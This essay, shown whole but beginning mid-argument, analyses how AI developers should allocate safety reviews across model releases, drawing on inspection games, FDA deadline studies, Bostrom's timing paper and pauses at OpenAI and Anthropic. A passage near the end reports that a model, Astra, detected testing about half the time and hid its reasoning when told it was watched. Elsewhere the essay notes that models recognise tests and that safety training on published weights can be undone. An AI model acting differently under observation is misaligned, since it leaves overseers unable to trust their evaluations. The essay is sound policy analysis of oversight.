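The result can change greatly if humanity is living through a *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a low level. A later version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, gives figures for removing 10% of a 20% risk this century. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the action is worth 16 centuries instead of 0.1. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the action is worth 2.8, and if it lasts fifty, 0.1 again.

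Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should do a lot to improve it. The second will almost certainly die within the year, whatever happens on the first day, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Greater wisdom, greater wealth and settlements on other planets might each reduce some risks, but he argues that none is likely to reduce the largest ones quickly enough. He leaves aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which is a large omission for anyone who thinks AI is the main danger.

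*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on an online forum, objects to the constant rate. A constant risk of 0.1% a year implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years, which the reply rejects as far too high. Some dangers, such as asteroids, return every year, but others, possibly including the arrival of superintelligent AI, may be transitions that people go through only once. The reply gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and describes this estimate as a subjective judgement.

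Adamczewski describes when each view would be true. If a few causes produce most of the risk, surviving for a long time is evidence that people have dealt with them, so the risk should fall. If new technologies keep bringing new dangers, each one adds a separate risk, and the chance of surviving 500 separate risks of 1% each is less than 1%. Minor updates to a familiar product probably resemble the first case, since developers gradually find its flaws. New generations of models are closer to the second.

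The two views lead to different uses of the review in the two-release example. If a safe series worth ten successes follows the second release, the organisation should review the second, which gives a total of 6.475 instead of 5.525. If every later release has an 80% chance of ending the programme, it should review the first, which gives 1.381 instead of 1.356 (own calculation). An organisation that expects the danger to pass should therefore use all its reviews on the riskiest releases before that point.

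A planner who can't decide between the views should give extra weight to the hopeful one, because much more is at stake if it is true. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls after two periods, as in Thorstad's figures, and a 90% chance that it never falls, the same action is worth about 1.7 periods on average, or 17 times its value under constant risk (own calculation).

### Releases that nobody can recall

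Some failures outlast the programme. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it. But when a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and keep them. People can then copy, modify and redistribute the model where its developer can't see it (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026).

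In the six-release example, an organisation could never go back to a release it had let through. This assumption is too strict for a hosted model but nearly right for published weights. Suppose a flaw would help criminals do 1 unit of harm a month for two years. A review before launch prevents all 24 units for either kind of model. Two months after launch, a review still prevents 22 units if the model is hosted, but none if its weights were published and the criminals keep the old copy (own calculation).

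This affects which release should be reviewed first. If the hosted model's flaw did 2 units of harm a month, reviewing it first would avert 48 units, and the later review of the published model would avert none. Reviewing the published model first would avert 24 units, and the later review of the hosted model would avert another 44, for a total of 68 (own calculation, if neither launch can wait). In this case the less harmful release should get the first review, because reviewing it late would avert nothing.

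A review of published weights also has to cover what the model can do after others alter it. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), Tse, Galeev and colleagues recommend that developers try to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the altered model can do. Attackers can often undo safety training with a small amount of further training. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because a model can't recover knowledge it never acquired, though users can still supply the missing information. Developers can remove this material cheaply only before training, so reviewers who first see a finished model may be too late to recommend it.

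Publishing in stages delays the irreversible step of releasing the full weights. Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, develops the GLM models and benefits from open release, so its example is not independent evidence that the evaluations were good enough.

The risks from lasting releases can also add up. Both Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each looks acceptable. If twenty published models each added an independent 1% chance of disaster a year, the total would be 18% a year (own calculation). The true total may be much lower, because criminals may switch to the newest model. However, developers often judge a release by how much it adds to the risk from models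 already available, and each release raises that baseline for the next. An organisation that never looks at the total could therefore approve, one release at a time, a level of risk it would have refused at the start.

### Losses too large to average

An organisation that knows how often very dangerous releases appear can save its reviews for them. But the threshold for using a review is a difference between averages, and some averages are almost impossible to estimate.

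Suppose the chance that a serious failure does more than x units of harm is 1/x^1.1, for any x above 1. The average harm under this heavy-tailed distribution is 11 units. Half of that average comes from failures that do more than 1,000 units of harm, and only about one failure in 2,000 is that large. An organisation that had seen 50 failures would probably have seen none of that size, and would usually underestimate the average (own calculation).

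The exponent is also hard to estimate. If 30 failures gave an estimate of 1.2, the 95% range would run from about 0.8 to 1.6. At 1.6 the average loss is 2.7 units, and at 1 or below it is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, which makes the average finite, but the average still depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. With an exponent of 0.8, the average is 75 units if the ceiling is a million and 311 if it is a billion (own calculation).

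The threshold for spending a review is then equally uncertain. If a saved review has a 50% chance of preventing one serious failure, it is worth 1.3 units with an exponent of 1.6 and 5.5 with an exponent of 1.1. An organisation that could avert 3 units by using the review today should do so if the exponent is 1.6 and save the review if it is 1.1, but it cannot reliably distinguish the two from only 30 failures (own calculation).

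Writing on insurance suggests that AI losses could behave like this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents seem to be getting rarer for a given amount of use, while the worst possible loss from one incident is growing. A falling incident rate is therefore weak evidence that the expected loss is falling. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), insurers have too few past AI catastrophes to measure how often large losses occur together, so they have to rely on comparisons such as cloud outages.

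Products that share a model can fail together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that when a widely used model fails, every company that relies on it has a claim at once. If ten products each have a 10% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, whether or not they share a model. But the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and one in ten if a single shared flaw causes every failure (own calculation). Expected harm, added up across products, is the same in both cases. An organisation that could survive one failure but not ten should therefore review the shared model more deeply than it would based on that total alone.

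### Deciding without a reliable average

One response is to cap the chance of disaster. An organisation might accept at most a 3% chance in a year, which allows about 0.25% for each of twelve releases (own calculation). It then needs to know only how much each review would reduce that chance, not how large the loss would be.

However, a cap treats all disasters above the chosen size as equal, so it gives no extra protection against the very worst. It also gives no reason to improve once the total is below the limit. The hardest part is showing that a release meets the cap. A developer of large models can't show this with random deep reviews, because it would need 299 of them without a disastrous flaw to bring the upper limit on the rate of such flaws below 1% at 95% confidence (own calculation). Its cap will therefore depend on expert judgement.

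Planning for the worst plausible case does not require probabilities. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates the average loss from the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, and tests whether the organisation could withstand that scenario. A low average loss does not show that it could. For example, a developer could use such a scenario to check whether it can withdraw a model within a day.

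Choosing which release to review by its worst case alone can be very wasteful. If one release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and another has a 1-in-100 chance of doing 500, a planner who looks only at the worst case reviews the first. That averts 0.1 units of harm on average, while reviewing the second would avert 5 (own calculation, if a review removes all the risk). People can also imagine a disaster for almost anything. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* quotes the economist William Nordhaus making this objection to the argument that a possible climate catastrophe should outweigh all other considerations. The same argument could apply to asteroids, new diseases and runaway computers, and they can't all come first.

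An organisation can apply a minimum standard without estimating the probability of failure or the worst case, and the standard covers releases whose danger nobody has recognised. It takes reviewer time, much of which goes to releases that turn out to be harmless. If twelve releases each need one week and the organisation has 20 reviewer-weeks, eight weeks remain, which is enough for one eight-week deep review instead of two. The standard protects only against flaws that its tests can find, and only if the organisation is willing to hold back a release that fails. A stricter standard for published weights than for hosted models would put more of the reviewers' time where mistakes last longest.

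The organisation can still use the threshold rule to allocate its remaining capacity if it limits the size of the losses it counts. For example, if it counts any loss above 100 units as 100, the average loss would be between 2.6 and 8.6 units, rather than between 2.7 and infinity (own calculation, for exponents from 1.6 down to 0.8). This limit ignores much of the harm from the largest disasters, so the organisation still needs a cap, a worst-case plan or a minimum standard for those.

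## When developers and reviewers adapt to the plan

The calculations so far assume that the review plan doesn't affect which releases arrive or when. But development teams often know the plan, and many would rather launch than spend weeks under review. They can change what they submit to avoid triggering a deep review.

### Staying under the threshold

In the six-release example, the first release gets a deep review only if the review would avert at least 0.634 units of harm. A team whose release would qualify, because a deep review would avert 0.8 units, can avoid the review in several ways.

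The team can describe the change as minor. The organisation estimates review value partly from what the team says, so this may lower the estimate to 0.4. The team can also split the release into two updates, each with a review value of 0.4. An update valued at 0.4 would not get a review early in the programme, because with two reviews left, the threshold stays at 0.5 or higher until only three releases remain.

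The threshold rises with the length of the queue, so a team that can see the queue can instead wait to launch until the reviewers are busy and the threshold is highest.

A team may do any of these things without meaning to avoid review. Small updates are easier to test and undo, and people often think their own changes are minor. For example, Anthropic's unnumbered update to Fable 5's safeguards would not have triggered a review under a rule based on version numbers.

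The organisation can make splitting releases pointless by adding up all the changes since the last deep review and comparing the total with the threshold. It can base its estimates on automated tests instead of the team's description. Timing a release for a busy period is harder to prevent, because the threshold should rise when there is a real shortage of reviewers. But the organisation can give every release some chance of a deep review, whatever its label, size or launch date.

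### How much random review deters

Game theorists study this problem as *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks someone who would gain by breaking the rules unobserved. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s. The field now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. In most of these games, a predictable inspector does badly because the other side breaks the rules wherever it expects no inspection.

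Suppose a team gains g by cutting corners, for example by skipping a slow safety test, if no deep review follows. If a review catches it, the team loses F, perhaps because the company cancels the launch. Let p be the chance of a review, and suppose for now that a review always catches a team that cut corners. The team's average gain from doing so is

(1 − p) × g − p × F

This is zero or less, so that cutting corners does not pay, if

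p ≥ g ÷ (g + F)

If a team gains g = 1 by cutting corners and the penalty for being caught is F = 4, the chance of review must be at least 20% to deter it. An organisation that randomly picks two of its six releases for review gives each a 33% chance, which is enough. Under an announced threshold rule, a team whose first release is worth 0.5 knows that the release won't be reviewed. It gains 1 by cutting corners, and a larger penalty wouldn't deter it because it would never face the penalty.

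Random review works badly when the penalty is small. In a simple example from *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), someone who breaks the rules gains 2 if nobody inspects and loses 1 if somebody does. If obeying the rules gains nothing, the inspector has to check two times out of three to deter violations (own calculation). A company faces a similar problem if the only penalty for skipping work is having to go back and do it.

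Reviews also make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games that allow for both missed violations and false alarms. Let d be the chance that a review catches a team that cut corners, and f the chance that it wrongly accuses a careful one, which then also loses F. The condition becomes

p ≥ g ÷ (d × (g + F) − f × F)

If reviewers catch 60% of cut corners and never accuse a careful team, the required chance of review rises from 20% to 33%, exactly what two random reviews in six provide. If they also accuse 10% of careful teams, it rises to 38%, and two reviews are no longer enough (own calculation). False alarms weaken deterrence because a team gains less from being careful if it may be punished anyway. AI models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so reviewers learn less from each review.

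### What randomness costs

Choosing reviews at random means skipping some of the most valuable ones. The table compares four plans for the six-release example, assuming each release comes from a different team and no team learns about the others' reviews (own calculation).

| Plan | Average harm averted by reviews | Lowest chance of review for any release |
|---|---|---|
| Use thresholds for both reviews | 1.48 | 0% |
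| Draw one review by lot and use thresholds for the other | 1.28 | 17% |
| The same, but in one year out of five draw both by lot | 1.22 | 20% |
| Draw both by lot | 1.00 | 33% |

In the second plan, the organisation secretly picks one release at random for review at the start of the year and applies the thresholds to the other five. This gives every release at least a one-in-six chance of review, slightly less than the 20% needed. The third plan makes up the difference by assigning both reviews at random in some years, without telling anyone which years. Raising the penalty from 4 to 5 would also work, since it lowers the chance needed to one in six.

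The third plan averts about 0.26 fewer units of harm a year than using thresholds for both reviews, which is about half of what an average deep review averts. The plan is worthwhile if deterrence prevents more harm than that. The random reviews also show how often the cheap tests fail, so the plan can be worthwhile even if deterrence prevents somewhat less.

### When a team can count the reviews

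The random plan fails if one team makes all six releases and can see when the organisation has used both reviews. The team can behave well until then and cut corners afterwards. If the organisation picks two of the six releases at random, there is a 67% chance that it will have used both reviews before the last release (own calculation).

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved this problem for an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and an opponent who can watch. One possible application is the theft of nuclear material in small amounts. If n periods and m inspections remain, and getting caught costs b times as much as an undetected violation gains, the inspector should inspect the current period with probability

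s(n−1, m−1) ÷ s(n, m)

Here s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With six releases, two reviews and b = 4, s(6, 2) is 16 + 24 + 15 = 55 and s(5, 1) is 4 + 5 = 9. The chance of reviewing the first release is therefore 9/55, or about 16%. If both reviews are still unused when three releases remain, the chance of reviewing the next one rises to about 19%.

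This schedule saves more reviews for the end, which cuts the chance that they run out early from 67% to 18% (own calculation). A 16% chance can be enough to deter a team, even though the earlier condition called for 20%, because a team that cuts corners on the first release gives up the chance to do so safely later. The schedule makes cutting corners on the first release and waiting equally attractive. von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to this schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

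A simpler method is to give each release a separate, random 20% chance of review. The chance then stays at 20%, whatever the team has seen. The organisation uses 1.2 reviews a year on average but needs more than two in about 10% of years (own calculation), so it needs a contract or a reserve that can supply an extra review.

The organisation should announce the chance of review and keep the result of each draw secret. Avenhaus and colleagues call this public commitment "leadership". The commitment is hard to keep because, when deterrence works, the random reviews find no cut corners and a manager will want to use the reviewers elsewhere. Suppose a review is worth doing only if it averts more than 1 unit of harm on average, and catching a team that cut corners averts 10. Without a commitment, the manager would review only if more than one team in ten was cutting corners, so some teams would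 keep cutting corners (own calculation).

*Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) offers a partial remedy. In its model, an inspector who also inspects to gather data stays vigilant, which reduces violations. Likewise, a manager who needs the results of random reviews to correct the cheap tests has a reason to continue the reviews in years when they catch nobody.

### Why a little more monitoring may not help

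A team that gets caught could change the product just enough that the reviewers no longer recognise the problem, instead of simply accepting the penalty. The discussion so far has left out this possibility, which Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) studied for a regulator and a firm in an economics working paper, *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*.

The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to adopt a harmful practice. If the regulator detects and punishes the practice, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. Because penalties are limited, the model has three possible outcomes: the firm obeys from the start, does harm until the regulator detects it, or keeps redesigning.

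A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the amount of monitoring matters. Suppose the firm gains 1 unit for each month that a harmful practice goes undetected, pays a penalty of 1 when caught, and can immediately redesign the practice at a cost of 3. Redesigning is worthwhile if the new practice will go undetected for more than four months on average (own calculation).

| Average time to detection | What the firm does | Detections | Harm |
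|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Redesigns every time | 1 a year | Continuous |
| 6 months | Redesigns every time | 2 a year | Continuous |
| 3 months | Stops when caught | 1 in total | 3 months |
| Half a month | Never starts | None | None |

Cutting the time to detection from 12 months to six doubles the regulator's work and prevents no harm, but a cut to three months ends the practice. Jin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their fuller model, where extra monitoring below a certain level can add work without reducing total harm. They also find that this level rises if the firm can use AI to redesign more cheaply. In the simplified version, halving the cost of redesign to 1.5 would make redesigning worthwhile again when detection takes three months.

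The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real firms behave this way. Still, a development team could easily do the same by blocking the exact prompts reviewers used and resubmitting the model. Reviewers can make such superficial fixes less useful by testing for the underlying flaw. The law article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* similarly argues that enforcement depends on how quickly an agency learns to recognise new forms of the same conduct.

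A larger penalty can substitute for faster detection. If the penalty in the example rose from 1 to 4, the firm would gain from redesigning only if a version lasted more than seven months, so detection within six months would deter it (own calculation). An organisation that can neither raise the penalty nor speed up detection may do better to monitor one type of product closely than to monitor every type a little more.

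False alarms also matter when people check what an AI monitor flags. Suppose a monitor flags 20 real problems and 80 harmless cases a month, and reviewers have time to check 50 of them, chosen at random. They would find about 10 real problems. With a more sensitive monitor that flags 30 real problems and 150 harmless cases, they would find only about 8. If the original monitor flagged 40 harmless cases instead of 80, they would find about 17 (own calculation). Jin and colleagues conclude that when reviewers are short of time, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the power to detect problems.

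### What reviewers do before a deadline

Reviewers also respond to the plan, especially when it sets them a deadline. The best-studied case is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or six months for high-priority drugs. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997.

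Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at other times, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Drugs approved in those months were also four to five times as likely to be withdrawn later or to need a serious safety warning. The FDA disputed the data. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among these drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

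KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter later corrected the figures. In the original study, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. He admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had also missed many. The corrected percentages are about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second (own calculation), so a few errors could change the ratio considerably.

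Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined a longer period. High-priority drugs still awaiting approval were about eight times as likely to receive it in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the 1992 law, and the peak for ordinary drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress changed their deadline. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected the timing of reviewers' decisions.

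The evidence that the rush made drugs less safe is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months had 3.3 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious confounders. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side was defending an earlier position.

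The difficulty of some drugs is not an obvious explanation on its own. Difficult drugs may take longer to assess and also cause more problems later, but the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline as well as those approved early. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that haste did most damage in the final stage of review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing risks. The last week of a deep review is similar, because evaluators and developers are then deciding what to do about the findings.

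Removing formal deadlines might not stop the rush. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in many countries surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even where no rule requires it. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects. About 20% of approvals come in the December surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020).

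A company that wanted an easy review could aim for December, though these results do not show that any did. Cohen and colleagues propose either spreading approvals more evenly or giving some approvals made in busy periods a second review before they become final. An organisation that releases AI models could combine the second idea with random review by making releases that reviewers approved in a rush more likely to be selected.

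### Whether faster review brings more releases

If review becomes quicker, teams may respond by releasing more often. A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each release costs a team K in preparation and waiting, and holding back one month's worth of finished improvements costs it h for each month of delay. If the team releases every T months, its improvements wait T/2 months on average, so its monthly cost is

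K ÷ T + h × T ÷ 2

This cost is lowest when T = √(2K ÷ h). With K = 8 and h = 1, the team should release every four months. If K falls to 2, the team should release every two months. Cutting the cost per release to a quarter therefore doubles the number of releases (own calculation).

The effect on reviewers depends on whether each review takes less labour or only less waiting time. If better tools cut the labour per review to a quarter, twice as many reviews need half as much labour in total. But if the organisation hired more reviewers and only the waiting time fell, twice as many reviews need twice as much labour. The new reviewers may then be as busy as the old ones were, unless the more frequent releases are smaller and need less work.

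Real-world evidence on how developers respond to easier review is hard to interpret. The software company that He and colleagues studied had many more changes to review as AI took over much of the checking, but it had also told its engineers to produce more, so it is unclear whether easier review contributed to the increase. An organisation could test this by giving a random half of its teams faster review for six months and comparing the number of releases from each half.

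The plan needs the number of releases because its thresholds depend on it. If 12 releases arrived instead of six, with values spread as before, the threshold for the first would rise from 0.634 to 0.79 (own calculation). A first release worth 0.7 would go unreviewed, although it would have had a deep review under the original plan.

The organisation could discourage unnecessary releases by charging teams a fixed amount for every release, reviewed or not. This would also make splitting a release more expensive. Charging for each deep review instead would give teams another reason to call their changes minor.

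## Delaying a release until it can be reviewed

A developer chooses its own release dates. If it has too few reviewers, it can release fewer models instead of deciding which ones to review less. This is the strongest objection to rationing reviews at all, and the argument has three steps:

1. Every release must meet a minimum standard of review.
2. Reviewers have a limited amount of time.
3. The number of releases must therefore fall until reviewers have time to apply the standard to each one.

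Suppose the standard takes four reviewer-weeks per release and the organisation has ten reviewer-weeks a quarter. It can then review 2.5 releases a quarter, or ten a year. If it had planned four a quarter, it would have to find six more reviewer-weeks each quarter, or merge or postpone some releases. Merging may be the easiest choice, because two updates released together may need only one review.

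The thresholds for spending two reviews on six releases don't answer this objection, because they take the six releases for granted.

### What fewer releases would cost

A uniform standard wastes reviewers' time on harmless releases. If three of the four planned releases are small updates, the organisation could review each for one week and the major release for seven. All four would go ahead within the same ten weeks, and the major release would get almost twice as much review as under the uniform standard (own calculation). This works only if the organisation can tell which updates are small. Quick tests miss some flaws and teams tend to call their own changes minor, so even the one-week review has to check that the update is small.

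Delaying a release also delays its benefits. A new model may do useful work that the old one can't, and an update may fix a flaw. But customers still have the previous version, so they lose only the improvement. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) makes a similar point about a general slowdown, during which people could keep using today's models.

80,000 Hours points out that while a company delays a release, its competitors can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. A competitor's unreviewed model may also do the harm that the delay would have prevented. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

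All three replies show that delay has a cost. Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how quickly review reduces the expected harm.

### When to stop waiting

Let H(t) be the expected harm from a release after t weeks of review, and c the cost of one week's delay. Another week is worthwhile as long as it reduces H by more than c. The organisation should therefore release the model when

fall in expected harm per week = c

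Suppose the expected harm from releasing a model after t weeks is 100 × e^(−t/4) units, and each week of delay adds a loss of 5 units. The expected harm falls at a rate of 25 × e^(−t/4) units a week, which equals 5 when t = 4 × ln 5, or about 6.4 weeks. Releasing the model then gives a total loss of 52 units, made up of 20 from expected harm and 32 from the delay, compared with 100 for releasing it immediately (own calculation).

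A more dangerous model should wait longer, but review should stop at the same level of remaining harm. If the expected harm started at 200 units, the best wait would be 9.2 weeks, which would again leave 20 units. If it started below 20, the organisation should release the model at once (own calculation).

The speed of review has a less obvious effect, as the table shows for a starting harm of 100 (own calculation).

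| Time for review to halve the remaining harm | Best wait | Harm left at release |
|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 2.4 weeks | 4 |
| 2.8 weeks (the example) | 6.4 weeks | 20 |
| 5 weeks | 7.4 weeks | 36 |
| 10 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 72 |
| 14 weeks | None | 100 |

When review works fast, a short wait is enough. When it works very slowly, waiting loses more benefit than the harm it prevents. The last row doesn't imply that the release is safe, since all 100 units of harm remain. The organisation still has to ask whether the model is worth releasing at all. In the main example, if a successor will replace the model three weeks after its launch, the model provides only 15 units of benefit, less than the 20 units of harm it would still do, so the organisation should not release it (own calculation, assuming the harm doesn't depend on how long the model is in use).

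Competition shortens the best wait, but some delay may still be worthwhile. If a rival's model would do 60 of the 100 units of harm anyway, a delay can reduce only the other 40, and the best wait falls from 6.4 weeks to 2.8. A company that ignores harm to outsiders will wait too little. If it counts only half of the harm, it will release the model after 3.7 weeks instead of 6.4, leaving 40 units of harm instead of 20 (own calculation).

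The rule assumes that review starts immediately. If all the reviewers are busy, the harm stays at 100 while the cost of delay accumulates. Waiting is still better than releasing the model unreviewed, as long as reviewers become free within about 9.6 weeks (own calculation). If the wait is longer, a planner who only compares costs would release the model unreviewed, whereas the minimum standard would hold it back. If the queue is long because the organisation keeps planning more releases than its reviewers can handle, the minimum standard is the better guide, since releasing one model unreviewed would leave the same problem for the next.

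### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to a much larger release, the launch of superintelligence. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Since they will all otherwise die within decades, he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

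His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three (own calculation).

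A second model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If it halves every year, the best delay is about 2.6 years, when the risk has fallen to about 3.4%. If it halves only every ten years, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die during a delay (own calculation, with life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years). As in the release example, Bostrom finds that an early launch is better when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

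Under many of his assumptions, he concludes that developers should quickly get to the point where they could launch, then pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on the person-affecting premise. He leaves the interests of future generations to later research, and he cites his own 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can be best for them if they reduce existential risk. Someone who gives future people much weight can therefore accept his calculations but reject his conclusion.

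Pausing only at the end also fails to address dangers that arise earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a developer's own use of a model can cause unacceptable harm, and that thieves could steal a model's weights even if nobody uses it. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to holding a finished model back from the public unless its developer also delays development and internal use. Both objections apply to Bostrom's plan if developers can use the model internally during the pause, though neither piece is a reply to him.

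Bostrom's argument for accepting high risks doesn't apply to ordinary releases, because it assumes that many people would die as a result of delay. Delaying a routine model by a month leaves people with last month's model.

### Shorter tests, then pauses, at OpenAI

According to Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A shorter period doesn't always mean less testing, since more people can work and more automated tests can run at once. But testers find some flaws only by following up on earlier results, and extra staff can't speed that up much.

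Outside testers had longer with GPT-5, which was released later that year. METR received access on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, and worked on the model for three of those weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* describes this as apparently the longest documented access among recent models. It also quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Four weeks is 20 business days, so the longest known period only just met the standard (own calculation).

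On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

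OpenAI used the delay to test its research systems by attacking them, strengthen them and extend its monitoring. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first because that research could shorten the delay. It also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. The company says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

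Delaying a release achieves little if the tests are uninformative. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra detected that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More weeks of the same tests would probably not have settled the question. OpenAI needed to find better tests or decide whether to release a model whose safety it could not establish.

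In September, OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the planned launch after the model did worse in safety tests. OpenAI described this as a postponement to give it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Skipping a version affects customers little if the next one comes soon, and it frees reviewers to work on the next one.

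OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and later acknowledged that this had hurt it competitively, according to People Matters. In November, OpenAI told Axios that its safety requirements may delay releases. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests and might never be released. Neither company announced a general halt to releases.

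### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries developed the practice. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI now uses safety cases too and says the work of its embedded evaluators complements them.

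Under a threshold rule, a release that gets no deep review still goes ahead. If a developer instead needs a convincing safety case before it can release a model, the release waits until someone has produced the evidence and someone else has checked it. A shortage of reviewers then slows the schedule, which is the outcome the argument for fewer releases supports.

Deciding what counts as convincing is difficult. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects any decision to block a model to involve contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is still immature. He still supports giving governments the power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks to the public (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). He would prefer to slow progress by limiting the computing power that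 companies use for AI research, which doesn't require a judgement about each model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of work. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights against theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay in an essay on 30 November 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that no incident caused the delay.

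Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This is closer to the waiting rule than a fixed date would be, because the length of the delay depends on progress. The company has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones.

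Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic decides for itself when it is ready. The critic still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic still launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the delay did not stop it from selling new models.

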